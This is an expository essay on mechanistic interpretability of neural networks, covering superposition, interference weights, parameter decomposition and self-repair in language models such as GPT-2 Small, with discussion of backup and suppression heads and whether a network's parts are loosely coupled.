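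In one recurring arrangement, a neuron reads two features with weights of 2 and −1/2 and writes to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but a false signal of 4 to the second. A second neuron strongly suppresses the second output in exactly this situation. Neither neuron's role can be understood alone, and removing the second would leave the error uncorrected. This is the mutual correction that Bechtel and Richardson associated with integrated systems, although here it links only a few neurons.

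Interference also makes networks easier to attack with small, deliberate changes to the input. Without superposition, the readout of feature 1 depends on feature 1 alone, and its row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can change many other features slightly and make the small terms add up. When Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

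Weak coupling on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't guarantee weak coupling on unusual ones. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to attribute the success of attacks on real networks to superposition, since it has other plausible explanations. They expected superposition to occur in real models as well as toy ones, but were much less sure that its geometry would carry over. They also warned that even if features are nearly at right angles on one narrow set of inputs, an account of the model's behavior on those inputs can't support general claims about its safety.

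### Interference weights

A researcher who had found every feature in a model would still need to know how the features affect one another. The obvious approach is to calculate the virtual weight between each feature in one layer and each feature in a later one. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that many of these weights, which they call interference weights, are by-products of superposition. Interference weights affect what the model does, but they don't improve its predictions and can make them worse.

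To show how useful weights differ from interference weights, Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case the useful weights were also larger, so a researcher could discard the small ones. When the network had to compute something more complicated than a copy of its input, the two kinds overlapped in size. In a real one-layer language model, a feature that responds to base64-encoded text appears to show the same overlap.

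A more reliable method is to remove each weight and see whether the model's error rises, but there are too many weights for this to be practical. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on typical inputs, did fairly well at finding the important weights in toy networks. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by tracing the connections between features on one prompt at a time. But that doesn't explain the whole model, and Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to doing so. They call their note very preliminary. They also think research on whether a model's aims are safe can probably ignore these weights.

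For the partition test, this means that a network could divide soundly into features with sparse useful connections, even though its weights show dense links between them. Those links do couple the features, but much of that coupling has no function.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of components, each of which should do one job. A matrix can be the sum of any number of other matrices, so a network with superposition can have more components than its activation space has dimensions.

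*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that trains components to split up a network's weights. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible, spanning few directions and layers. For each input, the method estimates how much each component matters, keeps only the most important ones, and adjusts them until they reproduce the original output.

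On the toy model of superposition, the method recovered one component per feature. In the pentagon, for example, each component holds one feature's direction and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, its component alone gives the right answer, and leaving out the other four also removes the false signals they would have produced. Braun and colleagues also recovered the individual functions in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, including functions spread over several layers. They knew the right answer in advance in each case and came within a small error of it, but left open whether the method would work beyond toy models.

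In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a small but real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one other. On average, only 205 pieces mattered at each token. Varying the number of available pieces eightfold hardly changed the number the method used, which suggests that the pieces reflect something in the model and not just the researchers' settings.

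Many of the pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, most pieces were spread over several heads. Removing one of these spread-out pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Attention heads therefore seem to be a poor way to divide up at least some of what this model does.

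The pieces do not account for everything. Using only those that mattered for each token raised the model's average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some pieces also took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the piece's direction or against it. This resembles an opposite pair, whose two features can share a single weight, as Olah and colleagues had noted. When they do, the weights for the two jobs do not simply add up.

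The hardest test was of the pieces that were supposedly not needed on a given input. If they play no part, removing any combination of them should change nothing. Partly removing them at random did only moderate damage, with an error of 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the most harmful combination of removals. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps. For comparison, it was about 67 when they set all the decomposed matrices to zero.

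The same test undermined a simple explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Six pieces alone raise this to 0.90, and they suggest that one path carries the information that a princess is female while another detects a verb that often precedes a pronoun. But when the researchers searched all the other pieces for ones whose removal would lower the probability, it fell below 0.0005. With a larger circuit of 150 pieces, it fell only to 0.44. The six pieces can produce the right answer, but the model also relies on many others, some of which suppress competing predictions.

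Even the larger circuit shows only how strongly the pieces influenced one another on one prompt, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to harmful removals is too strict a requirement, because a long enough search can combine random interference from parts that do almost nothing on a given input. They don't yet know how much resistance is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an account of the whole model.

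## Does self-repair show that a network's parts are strongly coupled?

Because of self-repair, removing part of a network can do less damage than expected. A network that compensates in this way fails the removal test, at least for the components involved. It is harder to say how strong the coupling is and whether it was already active before the ablation.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it contributes to the output with everything else held fixed. The residual stream is a sum, so multiplying the component's output by the row of the final matrix for the correct next token gives the amount that the component itself adds to that token's score. The total effect is the change in the score when an experimenter ablates the component and lets later components react.

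Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3.

Redundancy alone would not produce this result. Suppose two heads are redundant but not coupled, so that each adds 0.5 to the score whether or not the other is present. Ablating one lowers the score by the full 0.5, although the model may still answer correctly because the other head keeps the correct token ahead. A repair of 0.3 means that something later in the network behaved differently because of the ablation. An experimenter who checks only whether the answer is still right can't tell these two cases apart.

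### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported the first systematic study of self-repair. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, but for most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller.

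Two responses produced the self-repair. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The other response came from late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the model's top-scoring token. They lowered it less when the ablated layer no longer raised it, which can happen without any layer taking over the ablated layer's function.

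At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers reducing their suppression, while attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated.

One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so might encourage a network to develop backups, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggested that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so have a similar effect. They also mentioned superposition as a possible cause, but they tested neither idea.

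Despite these results, the same paper describes the model's layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because ablating one layer affected only a few later ones. In its examples, one attention layer compensated and the other attention layers hardly changed. Strong repair is compatible with loose coupling if the coupling runs through a few strong links. But the description fits attention layers better than MLP layers, many of which reduced their suppression at the same time. The description also relies on direct effects, which leave out what layers pass to one another. The earliest layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects, so later layers clearly depended on them.

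### Single heads and normalisation

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. On average, the models still compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

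Some of the repair happens without any later head or neuron changing its output. Before applying the final matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number, *S*, that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for slightly more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

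Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale has repaired more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation. They treat this figure as rough, because the fractions are so erratic that they had to cap extreme values before averaging. Replacing a head's output with zero can change the stream's length considerably, so some of the repair in experiments that use this type of ablation may be a product of the method.

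Normalisation couples every component that writes to the stream with every score, but only through a single number, the size of the stream. Someone who knows how much the stream has shrunk can calculate the effect on every score without knowing which component caused the shrinkage. This resembles the dependence "in an aggregate way" that Simon's second condition allowed, though Rushing and Nanda don't make the comparison.

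Individual neurons in late MLP layers also do some of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. On a given prompt, a few such neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied. This makes it hard to draw a boundary around a head and the neurons that compensate for it.

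### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The best-studied case of self-repair occurs in a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and researchers measure performance by how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Eight backup heads can also copy the name but normally contribute less, and two negative heads lower its score.

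*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what the more important of the two negative heads does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the name circuit, the negative heads suppress the name that the name movers have copied. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so their attention to it rises when the name movers are removed.

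Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the contributions change when all three name movers are removed.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Actual margin** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, although they had contributed 2.52. The backup heads supplied about half of the compensation from other heads, and the group that includes the two negative heads supplied the rest. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused some of the repair. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of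 their separate effects.

To find backups that researchers haven't already identified, Gong and colleagues use conditional co-ablation. They ablate each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the second ablation changes the output compared with the first. They score the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Their method reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard importance score from the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC was only about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting a general response to damage.

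Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head on measures of this kind in the intact model. The real backups are easier to find, although standard importance scores miss them. In the intact model, measuring which heads were active together with the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and measuring attention to the right name gave 0.96. Only the second measure requires knowing what the circuit does.

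### Recruited, or already at work?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond to an earlier component's signal in the intact model, and that self-repair is this response revealed by ablation, without any components being recruited.

They tested this mainly in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. For each statement there was a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Instead of deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues moved it in steps from its normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint between the two statements (λ = 0), to its value on the partner (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later direction contributed to the right verdict:

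contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed gain. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, "own" was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. Its contribution was therefore −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core at the midpoint and +0.40 with the core fully reversed. An experimenter who compared only the first two contributions would record 0.73 of repair, although the neuron followed the same rule in all three cases.

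Of 81 later directions, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate ones with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A slight curve predicted them even better, so the evidence for a smooth response is stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight one. Outside the range of values the core normally takes, the response levelled off and the rule failed. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for single heads, but the experiments used different tasks and types of intervention.

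In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten later heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The negative head that McDougall and colleagues studied dominated, with a gain of −0.89. Of the seven backup heads tested, five had small gains, between −0.02 and −0.13, and two had gains that were not reliably different from zero. So the result is much stronger evidence about suppression than about backups.

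The two 2026 accounts conflict over whether backups are dormant. Gong and colleagues describe them as becoming active when the main heads fail, but their measurements suggest a more gradual response. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by almost the same amount each time, with no sign of a threshold, and ended 15% above normal.

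The extra damage from removing both groups doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the head that adds 0.5 has a backup that adds 0.1 in the intact model and 0.4 when the head is gone. Removing only the head lowers the total by 0.2, and removing only the backup lowers it by 0.1. Removing both lowers it by 0.6, twice the sum of the separate drops. Either a backup with a fixed gain or one that switches on could produce this result.

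A third study suggests that suppression and backup have different causes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the same kind of name task into exact parts. When they ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32, stronger contributions from other components 0.51, and normalisation the rest.

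In the Pythia models, they also removed the name-copying heads' output from the input of selected later heads while leaving it available to everything else. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads barely responded. The backup heads must therefore respond mainly to other changes that follow a full ablation, not to the missing output itself. Ahmad and colleagues could still be right that the overall response is a fixed gain, since a gain can pass through several components. But an investigator could not find that gain by studying only the link between the ablated head and its backup.

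### Coupling on ordinary inputs and under damage

If backups were completely dormant, their coupling to the main heads would have no effect until something broke, so a network could pass the input test and still fail the removal test. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the coupling also acts on ordinary inputs, because a counterweight's output always depends partly on the core. This is stronger evidence against near-decomposability, but the coupling is also simpler to describe, because within the normal range the core's signal and one fixed gain approximately predict the later part's response.

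The evidence favours coupling that already operates in the undamaged network. It is clearest for suppression, which normally helps prevent mistaken repetition. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text. They suggest that many layers gradually improve a running guess at the next token, so a later head does a job if an earlier one has not already done it. This would explain why networks can compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. The explanation can't hold for every component, though, because heads that keep track of the previous token or continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired.

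Both accounts predict that damage will change how the remaining parts behave, which is the failure of locality that Farah described in the brain. But the size of the repair is a poor measure of how strongly the parts are coupled. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 from the margin. The 410-million-parameter model restored all of it, while in the 12-billion-parameter model the margin still fell by about 0.38. One reason is that the suppressing heads had been lowering the margin by only 0.2 in the larger model, compared with 1.1 in the smaller one, so the larger model had less suppression to release.

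This doesn't mean that the larger model's parts are nearly independent. After a somewhat larger ablation, the other attention heads in the 12-billion-parameter model restored a net 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 of the most responsive heads from changing their outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that many heads may respond in opposite directions and largely cancel each other out, but they have not tested this.
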